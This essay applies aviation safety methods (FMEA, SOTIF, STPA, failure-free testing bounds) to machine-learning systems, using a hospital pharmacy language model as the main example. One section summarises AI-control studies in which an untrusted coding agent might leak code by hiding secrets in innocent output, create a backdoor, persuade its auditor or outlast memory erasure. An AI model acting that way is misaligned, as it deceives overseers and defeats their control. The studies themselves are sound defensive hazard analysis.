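Bird-strike tests are harder to match to real conditions. Testers run an engine at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. Downer (2017) explains in *The Aviation Paradox* that they use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Engineers still dispute which species to use, how many birds to fire and at what speed. Even a perfect test of one engine would not show how likely an aircraft is to lose both, since a flock may hit both at once.

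The tests of the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, differed from the conditions it met in service. Its maker had tested the cabin under pressure, but the tests did not reveal that stress was concentrating at the corners of the rectangular windows, and two aircraft broke up in the early 1950s. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

### The case for experience in service

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, thinks failures like the Comet's are unavoidable. He believes neither tests nor calculations can establish that a new aircraft will be as reliable as regulators require. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he develops an argument from his earlier papers about why airliners nevertheless seem to reach that standard.

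He starts from what he calls the problem of relevance. A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and engineers cannot be sure they have listed all those ways. Mathematical models have the same weakness. The calculation for two airspeed channels, for example, depends on assumptions about their independence that nobody can fully test.

Small mismatches do little harm when engineers want a machine that fails once in 10,000 hours. But Downer points out in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that each additional nine of reliability, such as from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, requires engineers to anticipate events that are ten times rarer. At one failure in a billion hours, even an obscure interaction between a material and the weather could make the calculation wrong. Engineers also cannot check the calculation by running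 a single system for a billion hours, which would take more than 114,000 years.

Yet airliners turn out about as reliable as regulators predict. Downer argues that this is because regulators rely on the record of earlier aircraft more than they admit. They know how often previous designs failed, satisfy themselves that the changes will not make the new aircraft less reliable, and expect it to perform similarly. This works only if designs change slowly. He notes that manufacturers put composite materials and electronic flight controls in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised large savings in weight and fuel.

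Manufacturers also investigate failures and refine the same basic design. A lesson about how one type of rivet holds up in damp, salty air has little value unless the next aircraft uses similar rivets. Downer calls this kind of learning "recursive practice", a term borrowed from the historian Edward Constant.

Downer's main evidence from aviation is Concorde, a supersonic airliner that departed from earlier designs in its wings, materials, speed and cruising height. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash. Downer says this record makes Concorde at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners, but one crash is weak evidence of the true rate. If that rate had been one fatal crash per million flights, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights.

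Evidence from nuclear power also supports Downer's argument. Reactor designers use similar calculations, but only about 400 reactors of many different designs are in operation. Downer says major accidents have happened far more often than official assessments predicted, and cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years. Reactors differ from aircraft in many other ways, so this does not prove that a lack of service experience caused the poor predictions.

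Critics think Downer's standard of proof is too philosophical. He cites Constant and the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, who argue that engineers need useful knowledge rather than certainty, and that most of what they build works. Downer agrees about ordinary machines, but replies that claiming a failure rate of one in a billion means claiming near-certainty, so doubts that wouldn't matter for a pocket calculator matter a great deal for an airliner.

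Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regarded the switch to composite materials as a radical innovation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that airliners change only slowly. Downer takes their finding as further evidence of how conservative the industry is. His reply is not very convincing, because he gives no measure of how much change would be too much. Without one, it is easy to call a change small if the aircraft succeeds and radical if it fails.

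The safety record of ordinary airliners cannot show whether analysis alone would have been enough, because every successful airliner had both careful analysis and a long line of predecessors. But Downer's argument requires only that analysis alone did not produce that record, which the Comet and Concorde make plausible. If he is right, AI developers cannot reach aviation's level of confidence just by copying its analyses. They would also need evidence that a model's record in use applies to its successor, which is hard to provide when retraining can change behaviour in ways that nobody can trace through the weights.

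### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, a modified version of an earlier 737, had gone through the usual safety analysis, but two of them crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US crash investigator, the NTSB, a high reading from either of two angle sensors could activate MCAS, so one faulty sensor was enough. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS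 pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Boeing had assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and classed this as "major" in normal flight, even if MCAS moved the tail as far as it could. A major condition is allowed to occur ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one, and the FAA's ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so a design that depended on one sensor could pass. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots repeated the assessment in a simulator and the classification stayed the same.

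Boeing based its classification on the assumption that the pilots would readily notice the unwanted movement, counter it at once with the normal controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the tail.

Boeing didn't test these assumptions under realistic conditions in the simulator. It moved the simulated tail directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop but got none of the other warnings that a false reading would set off.

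On both accident flights, a false reading also set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before they lost control. A different crew had faced the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the motor. But the NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed, responded as Boeing had assumed.

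Much of this seems to be poor use of a sound method. A thorough failure table would have a row for an angle sensor that reads too high, and an engineer filling it in could trace every warning the fault would cause. FAA rules already required manufacturers to consider what warnings the crew would receive and what the crew would need to do. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft describes fragmented oversight of MCAS and a plan at Boeing to downplay the system. Stubblefield (2026), in *Boeing 737 Max*, similarly blames companies that put profit and innovation before safety, and the concentration of oversight within the industry.

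But the method had a gap too. The NTSB says that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and that Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models. A joint study by the FAA and industry warned in 2002 that no method existed for evaluating how likely human error was with a particular design. The NTSB was still asking for better tools in 2019. More thorough software testing would not have filled this gap, because MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a high reading, as its designers intended.

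Downer says avoidable design shortcomings caused the 737 MAX crashes, so he doesn't count them among the failures that no analysis could have foreseen. But they are still a problem for anyone who relies on a stable design. The 737's long record was evidence that the MAX was safe only where the MAX resembled earlier 737s, and MCAS was one of the differences. Downer also says that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification".

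The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Its revised software compares readings from the two sensors, stays inactive if they differ too much, and activates only once each time the angle gets too high. The NTSB had also asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every warning that could accompany a fault, for the MAX and other US airliners. The new law and the 2024 guidance on pilots' response times, mentioned in the previous section, came later.

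### How accidents change designs

After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorders and wreckage, work out what happened, and recommend changes. They usually cannot impose those changes. The regulator decides whether to order airlines to alter aircraft or procedures and to revise the rules for future designs.

Manufacturers also learn from less serious events. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how designers of a new aircraft study delays, heavy maintenance, incidents and accidents in earlier models. The FAA can add special conditions to its approval if service experience warrants them. According to Downer, Boeing collects such lessons in a volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers use when planning a new airliner.

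This learning depends on good investigations and on time to act on them. In its report on 2025, IATA raised concerns that delays in accident investigations were hindering safety improvements, according to AVweb. A quick response can also be inadequate. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure that required pilots to switch off the tail motor and leave it off. Recorder data suggest that, four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines crew switched the motor off but then turned it back on. The tail was still holding the nose down, and the crew had been pulling hard on the controls to stay level. MCAS activated again shortly before the crash.

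Investigators had already seen pilots struggle with several warnings at once. In 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic after its pitot tubes became blocked. French investigators found that the resulting messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly, and recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning. They judged EASA's response only "partially adequate". The NTSB noted the similarity ten years after the crash, when it examined how the 737 MAX crews had responded to warnings.

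## What happens when failure analysis is applied to machine learning?

Engineers can fill in only part of a failure table for a machine-learning system. They can usually work out what a wrong output would do and how someone might notice it, because neither depends on what goes on inside the model. But they cannot tell from the design what causes a wrong output or how often to expect one, and they have no good way to check that their list of errors is complete. Newer methods work around some of these gaps, mostly by analysing things other than the model.

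### A failure table for a language model

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a language model to read each prescription and the patient's record, then draft the instructions that the patient takes home. A pharmacist has to approve every draft. If engineers apply failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to the model, as they did to the airspeed sensor, their table might begin like this:

| Failure mode | Effect on the patient | Severity | How the pharmacist might notice | Cause | Rate |
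|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "once a day" for methotrexate, an arthritis drug prescribed once a week | Overdose | Possibly fatal | Compares the draft with the prescription | A guess: most drugs in the training text are daily | Unknown |
| Reads "QD" (once a day) as "QID" (four times a day) | Four times the intended dose | Depends on the drug | Compares the two, if she reads the abbreviation correctly herself | A guess: the two look alike | Unknown |
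| Leaves out the warning not to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner | Internal bleeding | Possibly fatal | Has to remember the warning, since nothing in the draft looks wrong | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tells a patient on long-term steroids to stop when she feels better | Dangerous lack of a hormone | Possibly fatal | Has to question advice that sounds sensible | A guess: such advice is common for other drugs | Unknown |

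A pharmacist could fill in the effect and severity columns without knowing anything about language models, because a daily dose of methotrexate is just as dangerous whether a model or a tired doctor writes it.

The detection column is harder, but engineers can still make progress. They can see that the pharmacist needs the original prescription on the same screen, and that a missing warning will be harder for her to catch than a wrong number. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists misread abbreviations among the language problems that can put patients at risk. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* warns that confident but false statements in clinical documents may go unnoticed and affect later decisions. The model's confidence may not help the pharmacist catch errors. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested language models that explained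 radiology reports to patients, and found that they delivered most of their safety-critical errors with high confidence.

None of this gives the engineers the pharmacist's actual detection rate. To get it, they would have to slip known errors into her queue and count how many she caught.

The table differs most from the airspeed sensor's table in the cause column. Ice blocks a tube, so the engineer adds a heater, and she knows from physics why it will work. A plausible reason the model writes "once a day" is that daily drugs are so common, but nobody can trace the word "day" back through the weights to confirm it. If the developer adds thousands of weekly prescriptions to the training data, she can find out only by further testing whether the error has gone, or whether the model now writes "once a week" for drugs that people should take daily.

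A wire has a fairly stable failure rate, but the model's error rate depends on which prescriptions arrive. If the model gets one in 1,000 weekly prescriptions wrong and makes no other errors, it will make one error in 500,000 drafts at a general pharmacy where one prescription in 500 is weekly. At an arthritis clinic where a quarter are weekly, the same model will make one error in 4,000. If the supplier updates the model, the hospital has to measure the error rate again.

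Published research provides little data on failure rates. The 2025 review *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* found that only six studies, a fifth of those it covered, analysed how their models failed, and only one examined risks to patients. It adds that failures may be specific to each task.

Finally, the engineers cannot tell when the table is complete. An airspeed sensor produces one number, so it can be wrong in only a few ways, whereas the model can write any sentence. They could shorten the list by having the model fill in a form with boxes for drug, dose and frequency, since each box can fail only by being wrong or empty. This would make the list of wrong outputs nearly complete, but not the list of causes. Patients would also lose the tailored explanations that were probably the reason for buying the model.

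Another way to extend the list is to collect failures that have already happened, as aircraft engineers have long done. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts 397 failure records from the research literature and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The records concern agents, language models that can take actions such as running programs or sending emails. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that links such failures to causes, warning signs and controls, and covers data, staff procedures and attackers as well as the model. Such catalogues are useful as checklists, but they contain only failures that someone noticed and reported. A table with one row per part may also suit agents badly, since *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) found that their failures rarely stay within one component.

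### Errors without a broken part

FMEA and fault trees start from parts that stop working as intended, so they handle errors badly when nothing has broken. A model that wrongly writes "once a day" for methotrexate has not broken, and neither had the hospital pump that accurately delivered a fatal dose.

Car makers' older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a system deviates from its specified behaviour. ISO 21448, their standard on "safety of the intended functionality", adds hazards from "functional insufficiencies". According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), these insufficiencies may lie in the specification or in the system's performance, and they lead to hazardous behaviour when particular conditions, called triggering conditions, activate them. In the pharmacy example, the performance insufficiency is the model's tendency to turn unusual schedules into common ones,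 and the triggering condition is a weekly prescription. If the hospital never required the instructions to name the day of the week, that would be a specification insufficiency.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes the process for an emergency brake that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians. Engineers start from the requirements and assess the risks. If a risk is unacceptable, they look for its triggering conditions and judge whether the system would respond acceptably to each. If it would not, they modify the function, update the requirements and repeat the process. Otherwise they move on to several levels of testing, after which they may also have to return to earlier steps. The pharmacy might modify the function by having a pharmacist, instead of the model, write the instructions for weekly drugs.

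The standard also sorts driving situations by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls the standard's explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe situations its most original feature. Engineers try to find these situations and make them safe, but they have no way of counting the ones they haven't found.

Another difficulty is that a component supplier may not know what vehicle its component will go into. Under ISO 21448, the supplier can state its assumptions about use and document the triggering conditions it has identified, as *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) does for path-planning software for cars. A hospital could reasonably ask the supplier of its language model for a similar document. But if the supplier sells the same model for writing poems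 and checking contracts, it has probably never looked for triggering conditions in prescriptions.

Component fault and deficiency trees bring these ideas into the fault tree. Marc Zeller, in *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees*, argues that engineers assessing AI systems must consider weaknesses in the algorithms as well as failures. His trees contain both. A deficiency combines an insufficiency with the condition that triggers it. For the pharmacy, part of a tree might look like this:

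- **Patient receives "once a day" for a weekly drug** (needs both of the following)
  - **The draft is wrong** (needs any one of the following)
    - Fault: the hospital's software sends the model a corrupted prescription
    - Deficiency (needs both of the following)
      - Triggering condition: the prescription is weekly
      - Insufficiency: the model turns the weekly schedule into a daily one
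  - **The pharmacist approves the draft** (needs any one of the following)
    - Fault: her screen fails to show the original prescription
    - Insufficiency: she overlooks the difference

The tree separates a number the hospital already has from numbers it needs to measure. Its records show that one prescription in 500 is weekly. If tests suggest that the model gets one in 1,000 of these wrong and that the pharmacist misses one error in 50, the chance that a deficiency harms a patient is

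1/500 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 25 million prescriptions

But the pharmacist may miss far more than one in 50 of these errors. "Once a day" looks natural on a medicine label, which may be why the model wrote it and why she doesn't question it. If she misses one in five, the risk is ten times as high. This resembles the common-cause problem with the two airspeed channels, but here the shared cause is that the mistake looks ordinary.

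Zeller says his method can show that all risks have adequate mitigations, but it can show this at most for the risks someone put in the tree. Drawing the tree may also be difficult when conditions interact. For example, a camera might detect a pedestrian in fog, at dusk or in a dark coat, but miss one when all three apply. *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) argues that fault trees do not handle well the interrelated conditions that affect a car's perception, and proposes trees that represent causes as matters of degree.

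### Analysing how the model is made

If engineers cannot find causes inside the model, they can look for them in the work that produced it. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, divide that work into eleven steps, from requesting data to studying feedback after release, and list what can go wrong in each. They adapt process FMEA, which car makers use on production lines. All but one of them work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving vehicle company that stands to benefit if regulators accept this kind of evidence. The other works for TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification firm.

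In the fifth step, engineers clean the raw data and convert it into a form the model can learn from. The table lists three possible causes of failure. Engineers may handle missing values badly, which can bias the model. They may also scale numbers wrongly or choose poor features (the quantities the model learns from). The suggested remedies are standard cleaning procedures, automated tools for creating features, and written records of every change to the data. The team then ranks the rows by risk priority number, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

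Suppose many patient records in the pharmacy's training data have no kidney test, and a program fills each gap with the average result. Some of those patients received lower doses because their kidneys were failing. The model might learn that doses vary for no reason, and later give too little weight to kidney tests. An engineer working through the row on missing values could spot this and mark the results as missing, with almost no extra work. In one entry for a later step, Schmitt and colleagues make the more drastic suggestion of not letting a model learn at all after release, so that it can't learn errors nobody has tested for.

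A reviewer can use a completed row to check that the team considered a known mistake and took precautions, but not to predict how the finished model will handle a patient with kidney disease. On a production line, engineers know that an under-tightened bolt will be loose, and an inspector can measure it. Nobody can calculate in the same way how many dangerous instructions result from gaps in 2 per cent of the training records. To find out, the developer would have to train the model with and without the correction and compare the results. Even a team that made no mistake in any of the eleven steps could end up with a model that writes "once a day" for methotrexate.

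Some of the remedies are also weak. Keeping records of changes to the data helps engineers find a mistake afterwards but doesn't prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues say that their method should be one part of a wider safety programme and that they have yet to show its benefits on a real project.

### Where the traditional process breaks down

The National Academies attribute the difficulty to the specification, which is always incomplete for a learned component. Its training examples are its only specification, and no developer can collect an example of every possible input. For inputs between the examples, engineers have to assume that the model's outputs change smoothly from one example to the next.

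A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its training examples, even if every one is labelled correctly. One system learned to tell bears from dogs partly by whether there was snow in the background.

Verification then becomes harder too. According to the National Academies, engineers cannot say precisely what it means for an image to contain a car, and existing proof methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. They could add a detector that switches the system off in conditions it wasn't built for, but if the detector uses machine learning, it will make errors too. It is also hard to test whether a detector recognises unfamiliar objects, because once engineers have collected examples of such an object, they will usually want to train on them, which makes the object familiar. The National Academies committee concludes that some of the assumptions behind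 these detectors cannot be checked before the system goes into use.

Its remedies change the development process more than the mathematics. It suggests that developers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each and collect enough data to meet it. It also suggests that a separate team gather its own data for verification.

Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, gives a similar diagnosis in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) but is more optimistic about repairs. He uses the example of a car cutting in front of a lorry on a motorway. Traditional engineers would list the possible collisions, set an acceptable risk of death, such as one in 100 million hours, and derive requirements for following distance, braking and perception. Machine-learning developers usually gather as much data as they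 can, often from sets that others collected for different purposes. Learning theory offers statistical guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If the lorry spends its time in situations that the data covered poorly, there is no limit to how large its errors can be.

He proposes that developers search for dangerous cases and train on them. In an experiment he cites, a program altered the paths of other vehicles in recorded traffic to make a self-driving system crash, and collisions rose by 376 per cent. After retraining on these cases, the system still crashed in 17.7 per cent of them, although such cases are much rarer in normal driving.

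Dietterich also suggests a check on how the model behaves between neighbouring training examples. If *f* is the learned function and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two such examples, engineers look for the value of α between 0 and 1 that makes this difference largest:

| *f*(α*x*₁ + (1 − α)*x*₂) − [α*f*(*x*₁) + (1 − α)*f*(*x*₂)] |

Suppose a network keeps a distance of 30 metres at 50 km/h and 40 metres at 60 km/h. At 55 km/h it should keep a distance close to 35 metres, and a distance of 5 metres would reveal a fault. The engineers would then add a training example at that speed and retrain the network. Dietterich warns that the calculation may not scale to large networks, and that it has to compare meaningful quantities such as speeds, not pixels. It is hard to see how it would work for the pharmacy, because no drug lies halfway between methotrexate and warfarin.

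He would estimate the remaining risk by simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then giving each one less weight according to how rare it is. One study used a related method on a system that finds runways in images. More than half of its simulated cases were failures, compared with 0.6 per cent under ordinary random sampling, and it estimated a failure probability of about 6 in 1,000. The estimate is only as accurate as the engineers' model of normal operation, which supplies the weights.

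Dietterich thinks machine learning can use these tools to fit into the traditional process for handling known hazards. For unknown hazards, he draws on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as a control problem in which people and organisations must keep noticing and correcting disturbances, such as budget cuts and unfamiliar objects on the road.

### Analysing control

Leveson's approach led to systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which she and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers who use it look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, whether or not any part has failed. In the pharmacy, it would go roughly as follows:

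1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is serious harm to a patient. One hazard is that a patient has instructions to take a dangerous dose.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The doctor prescribes, the model drafts, the pharmacist approves or rejects, and the hospital's software team chooses the version of the model. The engineers also draw the feedback that each one receives. They may find that the pharmacist corrects bad drafts but has no way to report them to the software team.
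3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for the wrong length of time. The pharmacist might fail to approve an urgent antibiotic, approve a wrong draft, or approve a draft just before the doctor corrects the prescription. The question about length doesn't apply to a single click.
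4. **Explain how each could happen.** The pharmacist might approve a wrong draft because she has seen 2,000 good ones and stopped checking closely. Or the software team may have replaced the model overnight without telling her that the new version makes different mistakes.

The engineers can find the overnight update without examining the model's weights. But if they treat the model as a controller and ask why it drafted the wrong instruction, they meet the same obstacle as in the FMEA table. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained controllers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether Leveson's tools need changes for systems that developers specify through examples.

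*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent to write code and run experiments but does not know whether it can trust the agent. Mylius studied the danger that the agent would send the company's confidential code to outsiders. The scenario came from a safety argument that other researchers had sketched earlier.

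Mylius's control structure has 14 entities, including the agent, the employee who gives it work, two models that monitor it, a human auditor, the software that passes messages between them, and a team that can shut everything down. He lists four of his 18 hazards, such as the agent hiding secrets in harmless-looking output or creating a way to get in later. These hazards came from a threat model that he assumed the company already had, and he used STPA to find the unsafe control actions and their causes.

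Mylius follows four unsafe control actions to possible causes:

- The team sees an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because managers want the research finished.
- A command to erase the agent's memory does not work because of a bug, and nothing checks that the memory is gone.
- The auditor approves harmful work because the agent has persuaded him that it is safe.
- The agent keeps notes in ordinary files, so that erasing its memory has little effect.

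Testing the agent alone would probably not reveal the first two. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. But he did not have anyone else analyse the same company without STPA, and he says other systematic methods might reach similar results. The earlier sketch is a poor comparison because it was not meant to be exhaustive. The analysis also covers only one kind of loss, leaves out the period before deployment, and gives no probabilities. Mylius recommends trying STPA on a real system with information from the developer.

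He also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to analyse the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but that judgement was made in hindsight, and one of the report's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

### Do these methods find more hazards?

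Leveson and her co-author John Thomas say STPA is quicker than older methods and finds more ways accidents can happen, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). *From Silos to Systems* (2024) compared STPA with FMEA on text-to-image models, and judged STPA more structured and better at finding hazards that arise from how a company works or builds the model into a product. We can't tell from these claims how much STPA or FMEA adds to what a careful team would find without them.

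Two studies from 2026 apply STPA to language-model agents, but neither makes that comparison. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They rejected FMEA because it concentrates on individual parts, and combined STPA with two related methods. One of their STPA findings is that staff may stop an agent too late because the alert reaches them late or the company's decision procedure is slow.

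Findings from the related methods would also matter to the pharmacy. When a company replaces its model, the monitors may still be set up for the old one. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The researchers also found that the public documents identified someone with authority to expand the agent's use but named no one with authority to restrict it.

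Carlucci and colleagues say none of this would have come from tests of the model alone. That is plausible, since the findings concern people and procedures, but an experienced manager might have raised the same points without STPA. They also expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards. So a finished analysis, like an FMEA table, may be incomplete. They did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice, which would require records that only developers have.

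*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines a simpler system, an agent that resolves calendar clashes. It can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting, and the agent reveals the reason for the clash when it emails her colleagues. This happens even though nobody has attacked the agent and each of its tools works correctly.

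Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to an AI agent by listing the people affected, what each values and how the agent could damage it. This led to requirements such as keeping private details out of emails, which they turned into rules for software outside the agent to enforce. In a small formal model of the system, the rules stopped private details from leaking and still allowed the agent to reschedule meetings. The study shows that analysts can turn hazards into enforceable rules, but only if they have identified those hazards. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a narrow task because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

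Few developers use either method. Hong (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, attributes this to the time the methods take and their dependence on experienced safety engineers, and suggests having language models do part of the work. That introduces new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds, among other hazards, that a report could go out before anyone has resolved its errors and that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

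Mylius has proposed a pilot that could supply some of the missing evidence. One or two people at an AI company would analyse a single threat with STPA, compare their results with the hazards the company's current methods had found, and record how long the work took. For a fair comparison, a second team would need to work without STPA but with the same time and information.

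## How much can failure-free testing prove?

Every row of the pharmacy's failure table had "unknown" in the rate column. The hospital can fill in that column only by running the language model and counting its errors. If it runs the model many times and finds no errors, it can use a simple formula to calculate an upper limit on the error rate, without knowing the model's weights. But a low limit requires a great many trials, and the formula is valid only under conditions that are hard to meet with a language model.

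### The 3/n bound

Suppose the model makes an error in any one draft with probability *p*, and that errors in different drafts are independent. The chance that one draft is correct is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* drafts are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the luckier the model must have been to get through them all. Statisticians often draw the line at a 5 per cent chance, so they look for the value of *p* that would give a clean run exactly 5 per cent of the time:

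(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 3,000 drafts without an error, the hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the hospital finds one error in the 3,000 drafts, the 95 per cent limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000.

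The 95 per cent describes how well the method works over many uses. If a hundred hospitals each tested a model that made an error in one draft in 1,000, about 95 of them would see at least one error, and their models would fail the test. The other five would get a clean run by luck. A hospital that already had good reason to distrust its model should therefore be less than 95 per cent sure that the model is good enough, even after a clean run.

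The same formula works for a machine that runs continuously, with hours in place of drafts. To show that a failure rate is below the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The fleet of a thousand aircraft in the earlier example flies 90 million hours in thirty years. If a particular failure never occurred in that time, engineers could conclude only that its rate was below one in 30 million hours, which is 33 times the limit.

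Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA, made the same point with a slightly different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. They worked out how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a system that just met this target fail once.

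| Systems on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A good estimate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten such systems.

### Fixing errors along the way

When a program fails a test, programmers usually fix the fault and continue testing. They might be able to measure how quickly the program improves and project that trend, instead of waiting for a billion hours without a failure.

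Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each fix cut it by about three-quarters. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet their target. If the trend continued perfectly, the probability would fall that low after 23 fixes, but the 23rd error would show up so seldom that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last error would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

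Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Errors that often cause failures tend to be found and fixed first. The remaining errors are harder to find, and fixing them makes less difference. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the errors were so obscure that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. In another project, testers ran the program almost twelve times as long, but the average time between failures increased less than fourfold.

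### The next period of the same length

A hospital may care less about the error rate than about whether the model will run for the next year without failing. Littlewood reports a result on this he published with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only a 50:50 chance of running for another *t*₀ hours without failing.

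The argument is Bayesian, which means that it starts with beliefs about the failure rate and revises them in the light of the evidence. In its simplest form, engineers begin by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives *t*₀ hours with probability e^(−λ*t*₀), so after a clean run they give each rate a weight in proportion to that number. They then average the chance of surviving a further *t* hours over all the rates, using those weights. The answer is

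*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability of no failure is one half. It rises to 91 per cent if the further period is a tenth as long as the failure-free period already observed. To be 99.9 per cent sure that the next 1,000 hours will pass without failure, engineers would need to have seen 999,000 hours without one.

Testers would need fewer failure-free tests if they started with good reasons to expect a low failure rate. An airliner's designers have such reasons from their failure analysis and, as Downer emphasises, from the service record of earlier aircraft. Their confidence in a failure rate of one in a billion must come almost entirely from those reasons, because no feasible test adds much to it. The developer of a new language model has far less evidence of this kind before testing begins.

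### Three million conversations

Copying software costs almost nothing, which gives language models one great advantage over aircraft in testing. Butler and Finelli noted that testing no longer takes impractically long if a system gets few inputs in real use but testers can run it quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, but language models come close because testers can run thousands of separate conversations at once.

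By the 3/*n* bound, three million conversations without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. If each conversation takes a minute, a thousand copies of the model can finish them in about two days. Tests on this scale are already practical for some simpler software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated system at a British defence laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on one processor core. At that speed, the 4.6 million tests needed for 99 per cent confidence in the same claim would take about four hours.

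Whether a failure rate of one in a million is good enough depends on the use. At that rate, a hospital pharmacy that drafts 200 sets of instructions a day would expect at most one failure in about 14 years, while a public chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day could have up to 1,000 failures every day. That might be tolerable if a failure were a rude reply, but not if it were advice that led someone to take a fatal overdose. To support a limit of one failure a day, the chatbot's developer would need 3 billion test conversations without a failure, as many as the public has with it in three days.

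These numbers are large, but a big developer could probably run that many trials. Making sure the trials are valid evidence is harder. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote the guidance in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* partly because firms were bringing safety assessors long operating records and putting the numbers straight into the formula. They say this generally doesn't work, because the conditions the formula depends on don't hold.

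### Inputs that match real use

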